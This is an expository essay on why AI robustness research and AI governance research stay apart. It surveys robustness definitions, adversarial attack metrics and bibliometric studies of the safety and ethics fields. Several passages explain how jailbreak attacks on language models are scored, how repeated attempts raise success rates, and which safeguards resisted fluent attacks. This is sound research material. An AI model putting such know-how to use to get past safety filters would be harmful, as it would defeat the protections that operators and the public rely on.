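# Robustness testing and AI governance: why research keeps them apart, and whether AI evaluation suffers

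## What robustness tests measure and what governance decides

In artificial intelligence research, robustness is the degree to which a system's performance stays acceptable under a stated set of changes or attacks. In a robustness evaluation, engineers alter a system's inputs or attack the system, and record how well it still performs. AI governance consists of the rules, institutions and responsibilities that determine how people may build, test, release and use an AI system, and who answers for it. Deciding whether a system is fit for use involves both subjects, because it requires a measurement and a standard to compare it with. Yet the two have largely separate literatures, and people disagree about whether this separation makes AI evaluation worse.

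### Robustness as a relation

*Robustness and trustworthiness in AI* (Hornischer 2026) begins its discussion with a well-known failure, in which a small sticker on a stop sign can cause an image classifier (a program that sorts pictures into categories) to label it a speed limit sign. The same classifier might still classify signs correctly in rain or through a dirty lens, so simply calling it robust or fragile conveys little. Hornischer works from an account by the philosophers Freiesleben and Grote, who treat robustness as a relation. Anyone who claims robustness must specify what has to stay stable (the target, most often the system's accuracy in use), what changes (the modifier, such as the input pictures), the range of changes considered (the domain) and how far the target may move (the tolerance). The system is robust if no change within the domain moves the target by more than the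 tolerance. Formally, d(T, T_m) ≤ α for every change m in the domain, where T is the target under ordinary conditions, T_m the target after the change, d the distance between them and α the tolerance.

*Lost in Vagueness* (Tamponi, Prunkl and colleagues, 2025) shows how much depends on these details by comparing two neural networks that look for disease in medical images. One detects kidney cancer in tissue slides. Its testers ran six attack methods against it, each at three strengths, because tampering is a plausible risk in digital pathology. The other detects signs of tuberculosis in chest X-rays. Its testers trained it on images from a hospital in Shenzhen and tried it on American ones, because the likely problem there is a change of patients. Both teams measured the change in the same score, but a good result on either test would be no evidence about the risk the other test examined.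 Tamponi and colleagues also want tighter tolerances where the risks are higher, as in clinical decisions. European law requires high-risk AI systems to be robust but leaves most of these details open.

Hornischer proves that, under one common definition of robustness, no useful classifier can meet a tolerance of zero, which would require that small changes never alter the output. The definition counts any change below a fixed distance ε as small. Suppose a picture of a handwritten 2 can be turned into a picture of a 7 through a series of realistic pictures, each less than ε from the one before. If the classifier labels the first picture 2, it must also label the next one 2, and so on until it labels the 7 a 2. A classifier that meets the requirement everywhere therefore gives the label 2 to every picture or to none. Letting ε vary from input to input makes the definition too weak, and Hornischer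 finds a probabilistic definition more promising. In practice, a classifier with a fixed safety margin will fail somewhere near the border between two categories, so someone has to decide how much of that failure to accept.

### Natural change, deliberate attack and the two usual scores

Natural robustness concerns changes that arise without anyone intending harm, such as a new scanner, poor light or a different mix of patients. Adversarial robustness concerns changes designed to produce an error.

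Testers usually measure robustness to natural changes with an average. *RobustBench* (Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues, 2020), a public ranking of image classifiers, scores resistance to common image corruptions as accuracy averaged over the types of corruption and their severity. An average is a poor guide to attacks, because an attacker picks the input that fails. *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (Carlini, Athalye and colleagues, 2019) gives the example of a system that fails once in a billion times. A million random trials have slightly less than a 0.1% chance of exposing the failure, but someone who searches for it may find it. People who expect no attacks also have a reason to run adversarial tests, because if a capable attacker cannot make the system misbehave, chance probably will not either.

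Robust accuracy, the standard worst-case score for classifiers, is the share of test cases that a classifier labels correctly under every change the test allows. A classifier f succeeds on an input x with correct label y if f(x + δ) = y for every δ in Δ, the set of allowed changes. On CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small photographs, one common test lets an attacker shift each pixel's colour values by up to 8 steps on a scale of 0 to 255.

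Nobody can compute this score exactly for a network of realistic size, so testers run attacks and count the cases the model still classifies correctly. Croce and colleagues run four attacks in sequence, each on the pictures the model still got right after the earlier ones. The result is an upper bound on the true robust accuracy, because a better attack might succeed where these failed. The most robust CIFAR-10 model surveyed in *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) classified 93.6% of unaltered pictures correctly and 75.28% under attack. Out of a hundred pictures, it gets about six wrong without any attack and about eighteen more under attack.

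The attack success rate is the share of attack attempts, or of attacked goals, that a test counts as successful. *RobustBlack* (2024) notes that this rate equals one minus the robust accuracy for a classifier that makes no mistakes on unaltered inputs. For any other classifier, the tester has to choose a denominator. Bunzel's figures give an attack success rate of about 20% if one counts only the pictures that the model first got right, and about 25% if one counts every picture that it gets wrong under attack.

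Language models produce text, so there is usually no single correct label to compare their output against. Testers instead try to jailbreak the model, which means getting it to help with a request it should refuse. Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026) describe the procedure in *Comparison requires valid measurement*. The tester takes a harmful request P, such as one for help building a phishing website, and rewrites it into an attack. The system returns a response R. A judge J, either a person or another program, marks the response 1 if it counts as a success for the attacker and 0 if it does not. In the simplest version, with one response for each of n requests, the attack success rate is the sum of the marks J(R; P) divided by n.

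Chouldechova and colleagues point out that the rate usually counts goals, and that a tester may allow many attempts at each. If a single attempt succeeds with probability p, and attempts are independent, the chance of at least one success in K attempts is 1 − (1 − p)^K. At p = 1% and K = 100, this is 63%. Two careful testers could therefore report 1% and 63% for the same system, which is one reason people dispute comparisons between published rates.

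None of these scores means much without a threat model, a statement of what an attacker wants, knows and can do. Carlini and colleagues regard the threat model as part of the defence, because without one a claim of robustness is often either impossible or trivially easy to refute. For example, an attacker who may rewrite the network's internal parameters will defeat any classifier. The threat model should state the attacker's goal because some errors matter more than others. The makers of a malware detector may care only about malicious programs that pass as harmless. Carlini and colleagues also follow a rule from cryptography and assume that the attacker knows how the defence works, though the defender may keep a replaceable secret such as a key.

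They also hold attackers to the stated terms. A researcher who breaks a defence with larger changes than its claim covers has learned something about how useful it is in practice, but has not refuted the claim.

The attacker assumed in a robustness test may not resemble anyone the system will meet in use. Carlini and colleagues call the usual threat model, in which the attacker can make only small changes to an input, "highly limited", and they doubt that real adversaries have much financial motive to fool self-driving cars about road signs. They defend the model because a system that fails this narrow test will almost certainly fail more realistic ones. That is a good reason to take a bad result seriously, but it gives much less support for trusting a good one.

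### What governance decides

*Open Problems in Technical AI Governance* (Reuel, Bucknall et al., 2025) defines AI governance as the processes and structures through which people make, implement and enforce decisions about AI, including the means of holding those people accountable. For a particular system, the questions are who may deploy it and for what use, what failure rate is tolerable, who checks, and who is responsible for the harm if it fails. A statute, a contract or a company's internal policy may answer these questions, but sometimes nobody has answered them.

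The question about failure rates connects governance to the mathematics. Freiesleben and Grote's definition includes a tolerance but does not set its value. Setting it for a real system means choosing an acceptance threshold, the test result at which someone judges the system good enough for a stated use.

*How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?* (2026) compares several safeguards meant to stop misuse of a language model. In a test with 300 attempts per safeguard, attacks written in fluent language succeeded 74% of the time without any safeguard and 3% of the time with a guard model, a separate model that screens for harmful content. With five of the six other safeguards, the success rate stayed within the margin of error of 74%.

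The experimenters graded replies instead of counting blocked prompts, because a prompt that gets past a filter may still draw a harmless reply. Their automatic grader refused to grade 240 of 8,003 replies, and treating those refusals as failed attacks would have understated attack success by 7 to 9 percentage points per defence.

A company considering this filter now knows that the guard model works against attacks of this kind and that most of the alternatives do not. It does not know whether a 3% attack success rate is low enough. That depends on what the successful attacks extract (rude jokes or instructions for a poison) and on how often one person may try. If attempts were independent, someone with fifty of them would have about a 78% chance of succeeding at least once. A rule outside the guard model, such as suspending accounts after a few suspicious requests, could therefore matter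 as much as further improving the filter.

Filters also block legitimate requests. Testers can measure how many, and *Constitutional Classifiers++* (2026), which describes a filter system for commercial language models, treats wrongful blocking and computing cost as constraints on deployment. But someone has to decide how much wrongful blocking is too much, and the answer depends on the use. For a child-safety video filter, Tamponi and colleagues would rather exclude some acceptable videos than show a harmful one. A hospital whose toxicologists need frank answers about poisons might well prefer the opposite balance. More attacks on the filter would also not settle who may switch it off for a trusted customer, who repeats the test after an update, who must withdraw the product if 3% becomes 10%, or who compensates a victim.

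### Three kinds of omission and three views

The complaint that robustness work "leaves governance out" can mean at least three things, and each needs its own evidence.

The separation between robustness testing and governance can mean that a paper proposes an attack or a defence and reports its scores without discussing governance. This omission is easy to document by counting papers, but it may be harmless if someone else uses the scores. It does more damage when the paper also omits a figure that the later decision needs. Bunzel complains that papers on robust classifiers report accuracy on unaltered inputs without giving an ordinary model's accuracy for comparison. A reader who sees 84% cannot tell whether making the model robust lowered its accuracy by two percentage points, which a business might accept as a kind of insurance, or by ten, which might rule the model out.

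The complaint can also mean that a test leaves out the institutions around the system. The test of the guard model included no account suspensions, human reviewers or monitoring for repeated attempts. The 3% figure could overstate the danger if a deployed service has all of these, or badly understate it if the service allows unlimited attempts. The omission therefore affects how to interpret the figure, even if the paper discusses policy at length in its closing pages.

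It can also mean that an organisation has no rule for acting on the result. The test may be excellent and the report may discuss governance at length, but nobody has agreed which score would delay a release or who has the authority to delay it. Finding this failure requires looking at how companies and public authorities make decisions, because research papers will not reveal it. Conversely, a paper that never mentions governance can provide a number to an organisation that already has a clear rule for acting on it.

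Different judgements about these omissions lead to three views of the division between robustness testing and governance. The separation view is that researchers should measure robustness apart from governance questions. The integration view is that a robustness evaluation is incomplete or misleading unless it includes governance questions. The linked view is that different people can do the measuring and the governing, provided they agree beforehand on the decision the test serves and its acceptance threshold.

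## How far robustness research and governance research have separated

All three views assume that robustness testing and governance are largely separate subjects of research. Several groups have tried to measure this kind of separation by counting papers, co-authors and auditing tools, and their results suggest that robustness and governance researchers mostly work apart. The evidence is indirect, though, because the largest studies compare AI safety with AI ethics. In these studies, AI safety mainly means technical work on keeping systems reliable and under human control, including robustness. AI ethics means work on fairness, accountability, governance and the social effects of AI. The gap between robustness and governance could therefore be wider or narrower than the gap these studies measure.

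### What earlier machine learning papers valued and tested

The complaint that technical papers pay little attention to a system's eventual use predates today's chatbots. Birhane (2021), in *Automating Ambiguity*, studied the most highly cited papers from two leading machine learning conferences in 2008, 2009, 2018 and 2019, and recorded the values researchers appealed to in presenting their work. Performance was the most common of 67 values, followed by building on past work, generalisation (doing well on new data) and efficiency. *Metaethical Perspectives on 'Benchmarking' AI Ethics* (2022), citing an early version of this research, reports that 87% of the 100 papers presented performance as a value. Highly cited papers show what a field rewards, which may differ from what most of its members do. Generalisation is close to natural robustness, so part of what robustness researchers care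 about was near the top of the list.

*Evaluation Gaps in Machine Learning Practice* (Hutchinson, Rostamzadeh and colleagues, 2022) reviews how researchers tested their models in a sample of 200 papers on language processing and computer vision from leading conferences held between 2017 and 2021. In 175 of the 195 papers that evaluated a model, researchers tested it on data distributed like its training data. Only 53 included a test on a different kind of data, which is the minimum for learning anything about natural robustness. Error bars or some other indication of how much the result might vary appeared in 26, and none analysed fairness.

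Hutchinson and colleagues distinguish evaluations that compare learning methods from evaluations that predict what will happen when people use a model in a particular setting. A researcher who wants to know which of two methods learns better can reasonably use a standard test set and a single score. Treating the same score as evidence that a model is fit for use is a problem because it requires further assumptions. They list six, including that the model's surroundings do not matter, that all errors are equally bad, and that the test data resemble what the model will meet in use.

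Some robustness evaluations drop the assumption about test data and keep the other five. A team might test a pedestrian detector in fog and snow but still count missing a person on the pavement the same as missing one crossing the road. Adding a robustness test therefore does not by itself bring a paper closer to the questions that a regulator or a hospital has to answer. The sample is small and covers language and vision research in general, so it cannot show whether robustness papers did better or worse than others.

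A more recent study, *Towards Evaluation Engineering* (2026), found a similar weakness in the software for running evaluations. It classified 16,560 issues that developers had reported with such software, and identified gaps in the adoption of uncertainty estimates and of alerts for drops in a system's performance. Someone deciding whether to withdraw a product after an update would want both the estimates and the alerts.

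### Who writes papers with whom

*Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research* (Roytburg and Miller, 2025) measured the separation between safety and ethics research through co-authorship. Roytburg and Miller searched 102,329 papers from twelve conferences held between 2020 and 2025 for 114 safety keywords and 102 ethics keywords, which narrowed the set to 11,831. They then used a language model to check titles and abstracts and remove papers whose main topic was neither safety nor ethics, which left 6,442.

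The keywords also decided which camp a paper belonged to. Each paper received a score

s = (safety matches) / (safety matches + ethics matches),

so that a paper with only safety keywords scored 1 and a paper with only ethics keywords scored 0. Roytburg and Miller called these papers pure and everything in between mixed. They counted 2,874 pure safety papers, 2,959 pure ethics papers and 609 mixed ones, and scored authors in the same way from the papers they had written.

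The keywords roughly separate robustness research from governance research. The safety list includes "AI robustness", "distributional shift", "jailbreaking" and "red teaming" (deliberate attempts to make a system misbehave). The ethics list includes "AI governance", "AI regulation" and "algorithmic audit". But both lists also cover many other topics. A paper on racial bias in face recognition counts as ethics even if it doesn't discuss rules or institutions, and a paper on the inner workings of language models counts as safety even if it doesn't test any attacks. Because the sorting relied on titles and abstracts, a robustness paper that recommends a licensing scheme on its last page would probably count as pure safety.

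The keywords were also imprecise. In a trial on 225 papers that Roytburg and Miller had labelled by hand, the safety list caught 91% of the safety papers and the ethics list 80% of the ethics papers, but the false-positive rates were 41% and 56%, so they added the language model. Two people later checked 120 of its decisions; one agreed with 109 and the other with 113. This is good evidence that most of the 6,442 papers belong in the sample, but weaker evidence that each is in the right camp, because the score still depended on the keywords.

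The main result is that 83.1% of co-authorship links joined authors from the same camp, in a network of the 4,564 authors who had at least two papers in the sample. In a second network, which linked papers that shared an author, 71.2% of links joined papers from the same camp.

The 83.1% probably includes collaborations by many people who have published on both safety and ethics, although Roytburg and Miller describe it as collaborations between people who work exclusively on one or the other. That description cannot be quite right. They class 51% of the authors in the network as mixed, and by their definitions, someone with only pure safety papers cannot have written with someone with only pure ethics papers, because their joint paper would have to be both. The links between camps must therefore involve mixed authors. The separate figures for safety (73.5%) and ethics (68.2%) combine to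 exactly 83.1% if every author belongs to one of two camps, so the calculation probably assigned each mixed author to the camp he or she leaned towards.

The method is also partly circular. When two people write a safety paper together, the paper makes both of them more likely to be labelled as safety researchers. Co-authors would therefore tend to share a label even if they had chosen each other without regard to field.

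Roytburg and Miller compared their results with two chance baselines, running each 1,000 times. The first kept the network and shuffled the labels among the authors. The second kept each author's number of links but rewired them at random. The same-camp share was far above both baselines. However, shuffling the authors' labels does not remove the circularity, because it also breaks the tie between co-authors and the paper they share. A stricter baseline would shuffle the papers' labels and then recompute the authors' labels.

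The baselines are more informative about another of the study's claims, that a few people connect the two camps. Roytburg and Miller traced the shortest chains of co-authors between safety researchers and ethics researchers, and counted how many passed through the best-connected people. The abstract attributes more than 85% of the bridging connections to 5% of papers, although the results table counts authors rather than papers.

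| Share of safety–ethics paths that pass through | Real network | Labels shuffled | Links rewired |
|---|---|---|---|
| the best-connected 1% of authors | 58.0% | 52.9% | 38.3% |
| the best-connected 5% of authors | 88.1% | 86.4% | 77.0% |

With random labels, the best-connected 5% of authors would still carry 86.4% of the paths. Most of the concentration is therefore what one would expect in any field where a few people write many papers, and the boundary between safety and ethics adds only a few percentage points. The network's fragility is also to be expected in such a field, since removing the 100 best-connected authors reduces the share carried by the top 1% to zero in both baselines as well.

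The distances between researchers also suggest a moderate gap. Five links or fewer connect 16.9% of safety–ethics pairs, compared with 21.5% when the labels are random. The figure is 23.6% for pairs of safety researchers but only 15.0% for pairs of ethics researchers, so an ethics researcher is, on average, slightly more likely to be within five links of a given safety researcher than of another given ethics researcher. By seven links, the difference between same-camp and cross-camp pairs is no longer statistically significant.

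These figures support the claim that most researchers write papers with others in their own field. Roytburg and Miller acknowledge that the figures do not show that the fields ignore each other's results. For example, a standards committee can use a robustness test even if none of its members has written a paper with the test's designers.

### Whether the papers take up each other's problems

Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh (2026), in *Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides*, examined the content of 3,555 papers. Their 1,775 ethics papers are the complete proceedings of the two main AI ethics conferences since 2018. The 1,780 safety papers come from an earlier collection of peer-reviewed work and from 35 laboratories and individual researchers. A language model scored each paper from 1 to 4, separately, on how seriously it engaged with the other field and on how far it brought the two fields'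 ideas together. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh called a paper disengaged if both scores were below 3.

By this test, 95.4% of the papers were disengaged. Of the remaining 163, 72 combined concerns from both fields without much discussion of the other field's positions, and 32 attacked the other field. Only 59 engaged with the other field and tried to build common ground with it, which Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh call critical bridging. Three quarters of the ethics papers and 60% of the safety papers never referred to the other field.

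About 20% of the disengaged papers dealt with robustness and resistance to attack, but none of the 59 bridging papers or the 32 hostile ones did. At the same rate, about twelve of the bridging papers would have dealt with it, and that difference is too large to put down to chance. This comparison bears more directly on robustness and governance than the co-authorship figures do, because it separates robustness from the rest of AI safety.

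It still doesn't show that robustness papers leave governance out, because the scores measure engagement with AI ethics as a field. A paper could explain which failure rate a hospital should accept and who should check it, and still count as disengaged if it never discussed AI ethics. A bridging paper might also compare moral theories without discussing who may deploy a system. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh describe disengagement as a deliberate refusal to take up the dispute between the fields, but the scores cannot distinguish refusal from having no reason to mention the dispute, as may be the case for a paper that presents a faster attack on image classifiers.

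The scoring also had limited reliability. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh scored 272 papers themselves and measured their agreement with the model by Cohen's kappa, on which 0 means no better than chance and 1 means perfect agreement. Agreement was initially 0.48 for engagement and 0.38 for integration. It rose to 0.68 and 0.62 after they read the model's reasons for the scores they disagreed with and changed their own where they were convinced, so the higher figures are not an independent check. Errors of this size could easily change the number of bridging papers, but they are unlikely to turn a majority of 95% into a minority. A separate weakness is that one person assigned the robustness label from titles and abstracts.

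The same study also found much common ground. Opaque systems, irreproducible results and inadequate governance are concerns in both fields. But ethics papers mostly treat governance as a way to assign liability and hold people to account, while safety papers treat it more as a way to keep a system technically robust and reliable throughout its life. Some safety papers approach governance through safety cases, which are structured arguments, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. Papers on jailbreaking have also begun to appear at the ethics conferences.

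Among the bridging papers, 13 of the 38 from AI safety addressed public oversight and the powers it needs, compared with one of the 21 from AI ethics. These numbers are small, but they are some evidence against the view that technical researchers have no interest in governance and leave it to everyone else.

### Counting robustness as governance

The size of the gap also depends on how one defines governance. In *Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research*, Strauss, Moure and colleagues (2025) define AI governance research as technical and applied research on safety and reliability, before and after a system's release. Under this definition, a paper on jailbreaking is governance research, so the separation disappears. Strauss and colleagues worry instead about the gap between research on models in the laboratory and research on products that people already use.

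"Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research" covers 9,439 papers on generative AI from five companies and six American universities, published between January 2020 and March 2025. It classifies 1,178 of them as safety and reliability research. A language model assigned each of these to one of eight categories. Robustness work falls partly under testing and evaluation and partly under privacy and security, while work on law and standards falls under policy and governance. Because each paper could have only one category, a jailbreaking paper with a long discussion of regulation would not be counted as a policy paper.

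Corporate research increasingly focused on testing models before release and on alignment, which means training a model to behave as people intend. Only 4% of corporate generative AI papers (67 of 1,527) and 6% of academic ones (217 of 3,578) dealt with high-stakes topics such as medicine, finance, misinformation, persuasion and copyright. These totals include all generative AI papers, not just the 1,178 about safety, and are adjusted so that a paper with half its authors at a company counts as half a paper for that company. An appendix gives somewhat lower totals, which would raise the shares to about 5% and 7%.

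Strauss and colleagues found these papers by searching titles and abstracts for words such as "hospital", "financial" and "phishing". A paper on predicting share prices could therefore count as high-stakes research, and only 18% of the finance papers were about safety. The search would also miss a robustness paper that discussed acceptable failure rates in general terms. The 4% and 6% show that generative AI researchers at these institutions rarely wrote about certain sensitive uses, but readers can infer little from them about whether robustness researchers ignored governance.

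Strauss and colleagues found only four papers on moderation and filtering, although these safeguards affect what happens when someone attacks a real product. They also asked two language models to estimate how many of the testing and evaluation papers dealt substantively with systems after release. The estimates ranged from about 15% to 35%, with many papers left unclassified, so they are rough.

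The sample probably makes the gap look wider than it is, because Strauss and colleagues left out system cards, the documents in which companies describe a new model and the safety tests they ran on it. A system card is a likely place for a company to explain how the results of an attack test affected its decision to release a model.

### The tools that auditors have

An auditor of a system already in use needs both a standard to apply and a way to test the system. In *Towards AI Accountability Infrastructure*, Ojewale, Steed and colleagues (2024) catalogued 390 tools for AI audits and held 27 interviews with 35 practitioners. A 2025 workshop abstract, *Technical AI Governance in Practice*, puts the number of tools at over 400.

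The two largest groups were tools for setting and managing standards, with about 190 entries, and tools for analysing performance, with about 120. Performance tools include software for attacking image classifiers. By contrast, about 45 tools helped auditors discover harms, about 14 helped people press for changes afterwards, and two helped auditors communicate their results. (The counts in the text and the main table differ slightly.)

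Standards make up the largest group of tools, but only 8% of them included any code or data, whereas in every other category most tools did. Auditors had plenty of documents that set out principles and programs that produced scores, but much less that connected the two. One interviewee, from a technology start-up, described a "culture or communications gap" between legal staff and engineers. Another, from a civil society group, said that even with a legal benchmark in mind it was unclear which metrics to use. Ojewale and colleagues also cite a survey of 152 audit practitioners in which only 7% used a standardised framework for the audit as a whole.

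A count of tools doesn't measure how often people use them, and some of the shortages may not matter much. Auditors can report their findings in an ordinary document, so it is unclear whether it matters that only two tools exist for reporting. Ojewale and colleagues recruited interviewees largely through their own contacts, held 22 of the 27 interviews in North America, and stopped adding tools in September 2023, before much of the current testing of language models. The interviews are still useful because the interviewees have to connect test results to standards as part of their job.

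*Technical AI Governance in Practice* also gives an example of what joining the two fields can reveal. It describes tests in six languages which showed that language models' performance was fragile across languages. To a robustness researcher this is a result about a change of input, but it also matters to a regulator, because a good score in English may be no reason to approve a system for people who will use it in another language.

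### What a direct count would involve

None of these studies measures how often robustness papers discuss governance. A new study could do so by drawing a random sample of machine learning and security conference papers that propose or test an attack or a defence. A sample of 400 would give a margin of error of at most about five percentage points. Two people would independently read each paper in full, because policy discussions often come at the end. An automatic method might eventually do some of this work, but the one in *Automatic Detection of Research Values from Scientific Abstracts Across Computer Science Subfields* (2025) covers only abstracts, and extending it to full papers is still a plan.

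A paper can leave governance out in more than one way, so a single yes-or-no question would not be enough. The readers should record separately whether a paper mentions a law or a regulator, whether it names a use for the system and an acceptable failure rate, and whether it reports the figures needed for a later decision, such as how many attempts an attacker was allowed.

The study would also need a comparison group, such as papers on making models faster from the same conferences. If those papers mention governance just as rarely, the omission is a general habit of technical writing and has little to do with robustness. A matching sample of governance papers would show how many name a threat model or a test, since the separation could equally come from governance research. Finally, the researchers could trace which robustness results later appeared in system cards, technical standards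 or regulators' decisions, to see whether other people had used them.

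## Why robustness papers leave governance out

Researchers have offered several explanations for the gap between robustness and governance, including the field's origins and the interests of the companies that fund much of it. A cause justifies leaving governance out if including it would make a robustness paper no more useful, or if someone else is better placed to answer the governance question. Other causes, such as page limits, explain the omission but don't justify it.

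### A toy problem that became a field

Security researchers studied attacks on learning systems before deep learning existed. *Wild Patterns* (Biggio and Roli, 2017) traces this work back more than ten years. Much of it dealt with spam filters, malware detectors and network security, where attackers were already active. Sculley, Wachman and Brodley noticed that spammers misspelt telltale words to get past filters, and designed a filter that could handle the misspellings. The filter didn't stop every spammer, but its purpose and the attackers were clear.

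Research on small changes to images began as a puzzle about neural networks, with no security purpose. Szegedy and colleagues found that altering a picture too slightly for a person to notice could change the label a network gave it. According to *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research* (Gilmer, Adams and colleagues, 2018), Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy then chose changes of limited size as a toy problem because the results were easy to score. If a change is small enough, the picture's correct label stays the same, so nobody has to check it. The three hoped that solutions would carry over to harder problems. Goodfellow also co-wrote the 2018 paper, so this account of their intention is first-hand.

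Well over fifty papers then adopted much the same rules. The attacker gets a random picture from a dataset and may change it by no more than a fixed distance ε. Many of these papers presented their defences as contributions to security. One claimed that small changes "pose a great security danger to the deployment of commercial machine learning systems". Gilmer and colleagues looked for a real product or service whose attackers would have to make their changes undetectable, and found no compelling example. They concluded that papers on defences had mostly studied abstract games unrelated to any specific security concern, and had little connection to earlier security research.

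One example from the robustness literature is illegal streaming. A pirate wants to show a pay-per-view boxing match to people who haven't paid, and an automated system compares streams with the original to find copies and shut them down. The pirate can crop the picture, add a large background or film a television screen. These changes alter the pixels enormously, so a defence against changes smaller than a set limit, ε, offers no assurance against them. Viewers can see the changes but don't mind, because they want the pirate to succeed, so the pirate only has to keep the match watchable.

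The standard game also leaves out the people and rules around the classifier. Gilmer and colleagues discuss these in a related case, where someone tries to post compromising pictures of another person on social media. A weak classifier may be enough if the site bans an account after its first attempt or lets users report pictures.

Gilmer and colleagues also tried a more realistic attack on the best defence then available for MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits. Other researchers had repeatedly failed to break this defence under the standard rules. When Gilmer and colleagues altered only the background and left the digit readable, the defended model failed every time. A cruder attack, which drew a line across the picture at a random angle, took a median of six tries to succeed and required no knowledge of the model. The defence's developers had never claimed that it would resist such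 changes, so by the rule that Carlini and colleagues apply to attackers, these results do not refute the original claim. But they show that the claim would be little help to someone choosing a content filter.

This history is good evidence for how the omission began. The pattern is consistent, although Gilmer and colleagues often had to infer a paper's rules from its experiments because the paper didn't state them. The history also justifies some of the omissions. Carlini and colleagues point out that small changes to inputs expose a very large gap between human and machine perception, which makes robustness a measure of scientific progress in its own right. Researchers who investigate this gap don't need to say what failure rate a hospital should accept, but those who claim to protect commercial systems need at least to say which systems, and from whom.

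### Few known attackers, and little demand

For years, organisations that used machine learning gave researchers little reason to think about deployment. *Ares* (2022), which presents a tool for simulating attackers and defenders, cites a survey in which most organisations knew about adversarial examples but lacked tools to study them. One comment was that the subject "looks futuristic".

They may have had good reason to feel this way. *Evasion Adversarial Attacks Remain Impractical Against ML-based Network Intrusion Detection Systems* (2023) describes an industry-academic collaboration, led by Apruzzese, that could not identify any real attacker who computed gradients. (Gradients show how each small change to an input would affect a model's output, and the standard attacks on image classifiers rely on them.) *A No-Defense Defense Against Gradient-Based Adversarial Attacks on ML-NIDS* (2026)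 makes the same point about intrusion detection, and adds that outsiders can't normally see such a system's gradients or send it trial queries. *You Don't Need Robust Machine Learning to Manage Adversarial Attack Risks* (2023) reviews published cases of supposedly real attacks. In some, the attackers were academics with no malicious purpose, so it was unclear who would want to carry out the attack in earnest.

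Without known attackers, no victims seek compensation and no regulators ask what failure rate is tolerable. This could explain why researchers rarely discussed such questions, although companies may also have missed attacks or kept quiet about them. The lack of known attackers is a poor justification for the omission in papers that cited security as their motive. If attackers were hard to find, those papers should have told readers so, because it affects the risk.

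### What changed with language models

Research on language models made it harder to leave policy out. *Position* (Rando, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) argues that robustness problems have become harder to define, solve and evaluate. In particular, "harmful" has no formal definition, so whoever scores a jailbreak has to adopt some rule about what the model should refuse, even if the paper doesn't explain that rule.

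The attackers also became more realistic. They may write any prompt, spread a request over a long conversation, or retrain the model if they can obtain it. Rando and colleagues report that people still find stronger attacks than automated methods do, often through role-play or persuasion. This weakens the old complaint that robustness researchers study unrealistic attackers. Rando and colleagues consider the view that the field is finally working on real security instead of toy problems, but they worry that without limits on the attacker, researchers can no longer compare results or tell whether defences are improving.

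They recommend that each paper state whether it aims to expose a real and immediate danger or to advance scientific understanding. Demonstrating a danger can be valuable even if nobody can measure the harm precisely. For advancing scientific understanding, they prefer small, formal problems, because these let researchers measure progress, compare methods and build on earlier results. Seven years earlier, Gilmer and colleagues had similarly asked researchers either to study a realistic threat or to give some other reason for studying small changes.

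Robustness papers could state their purpose in a sentence or two, which would let readers see which omissions matter. Readers could excuse a paper with a scientific aim for having no acceptance threshold, but expect a paper about protecting users to describe the users and the service.

### What conferences reward

Publication incentives may explain why the standard game lasted so long after critics pointed out its limits. *Dead Zone of Accountability* (Kou, Calacci and Lin, 2025) describes a common way of organising machine learning research, in which everyone uses the same public data, tasks and scoring method. RobustBench, the public ranking of image classifiers, largely fits this description. Researchers can move up the ranking by raising a defence's robust accuracy by a percentage point, but not by explaining how much robustness a particular hospital needs.

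There is little direct evidence that reviewers penalize robustness papers for discussing deployment. Kou and colleagues cite a group of computer networking researchers who tried to depart from the usual technical framing. Reviewers repeatedly rejected their submissions as irrelevant or trivial, and the group compromised on how it presented the societal impact of its work. But this is one group's experience in a different field. A stronger test would compare the acceptance rates of robustness papers that discuss deployment with those of similar papers that don't, and Kou and colleagues don't make this comparison.

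Rankings also have a legitimate purpose, because a shared test makes it easier to correct overstated results. Gilmer and colleagues note that later researchers showed 18 published defences to be weaker than first reported. But a ranking only justifies leaving governance out of the score, and researchers can still discuss it elsewhere in the paper.

### What conferences ask

Machine learning conferences have tried to make researchers consider the effects of their work. NeurIPS (2021), one of the largest, introduced a checklist developed with dozens of researchers and with experts in AI ethics. The 2026 version has sixteen questions, and the organisers reject papers without it before review. One question asks whether the paper discusses positive and negative societal impacts. Authors may answer "yes", "no" or "N/A" (here meaning that the work has no societal impact), with a short justification.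 NeurIPS tells authors that "no" and "N/A" are generally not grounds for rejection, and that it expects many papers to be foundational research with no particular application.

The question itself is a larger problem than this escape clause, because it is about what harm the work might do. A better defence for image classifiers may do no obvious harm, so an author could honestly describe its benefits, mention a remote risk and answer "yes" without saying anything about acceptable failure rates or who should check them. The guidance even lists providing defences alongside attacks as a way to mitigate harm. Other questions cover limitations and error bars, which help people who later have to make a decision, but none covers what decision the results could support.

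Page limits also matter. NeurIPS's 2025 guidance did not require a separate section on broader impacts and gave authors no extra pages for one, so any such discussion in the main text had to share nine pages with the experiments. For 2026, ICML requires an impact statement in main-track papers and doesn't count it toward the eight-page limit. If page limits are a major cause, robustness papers at ICML should discuss governance more often than those at NeurIPS, a prediction that researchers could test.

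Some recent conference rules give authors more reason to discuss governance. NeurIPS now has a category for "Use-Inspired" papers, which address the needs of a specific real-world application and often involve experts from that field. Its guidelines call for reviewers of evaluations and datasets to reward authors for being open about negative impacts. EMNLP, a conference on language processing, began publishing authors' checklist answers with their papers in 2025, according to ACL Rolling Review's *EMNLP 2025 to include Responsible NLP Checklists as Paper Appendices* (2025). ICML makes authors responsible for complying with the EU AI Act where it applies, but this covers how they conduct the research and does not require them to explain how a regulator might use the results.

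The checklist can't have caused the omission, because Gilmer and colleagues described the omission three years before NeurIPS introduced the checklist. At most, the conferences have failed to correct it. Being allowed to answer "N/A" doesn't justify an omission either, since whether that answer is reasonable depends on what else the paper claims.

### Claims that nobody has to defend

Kou and colleagues criticize what they call social claims, which are statements about the social benefits or practical abilities of a new method. They argue that researchers gain money and influence from such claims but face no consequences when the benefits fail to appear. They call this a "dead zone of accountability", a part of the research system that resists scrutiny. They adapt the phrase from the anthropologist David Graeber, who wrote that bureaucracies make powerless people do the work of understanding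 powerful ones. In their view, auditors, regulators and affected communities have to learn how machine learning works, while its inventors rarely have to learn about these groups.

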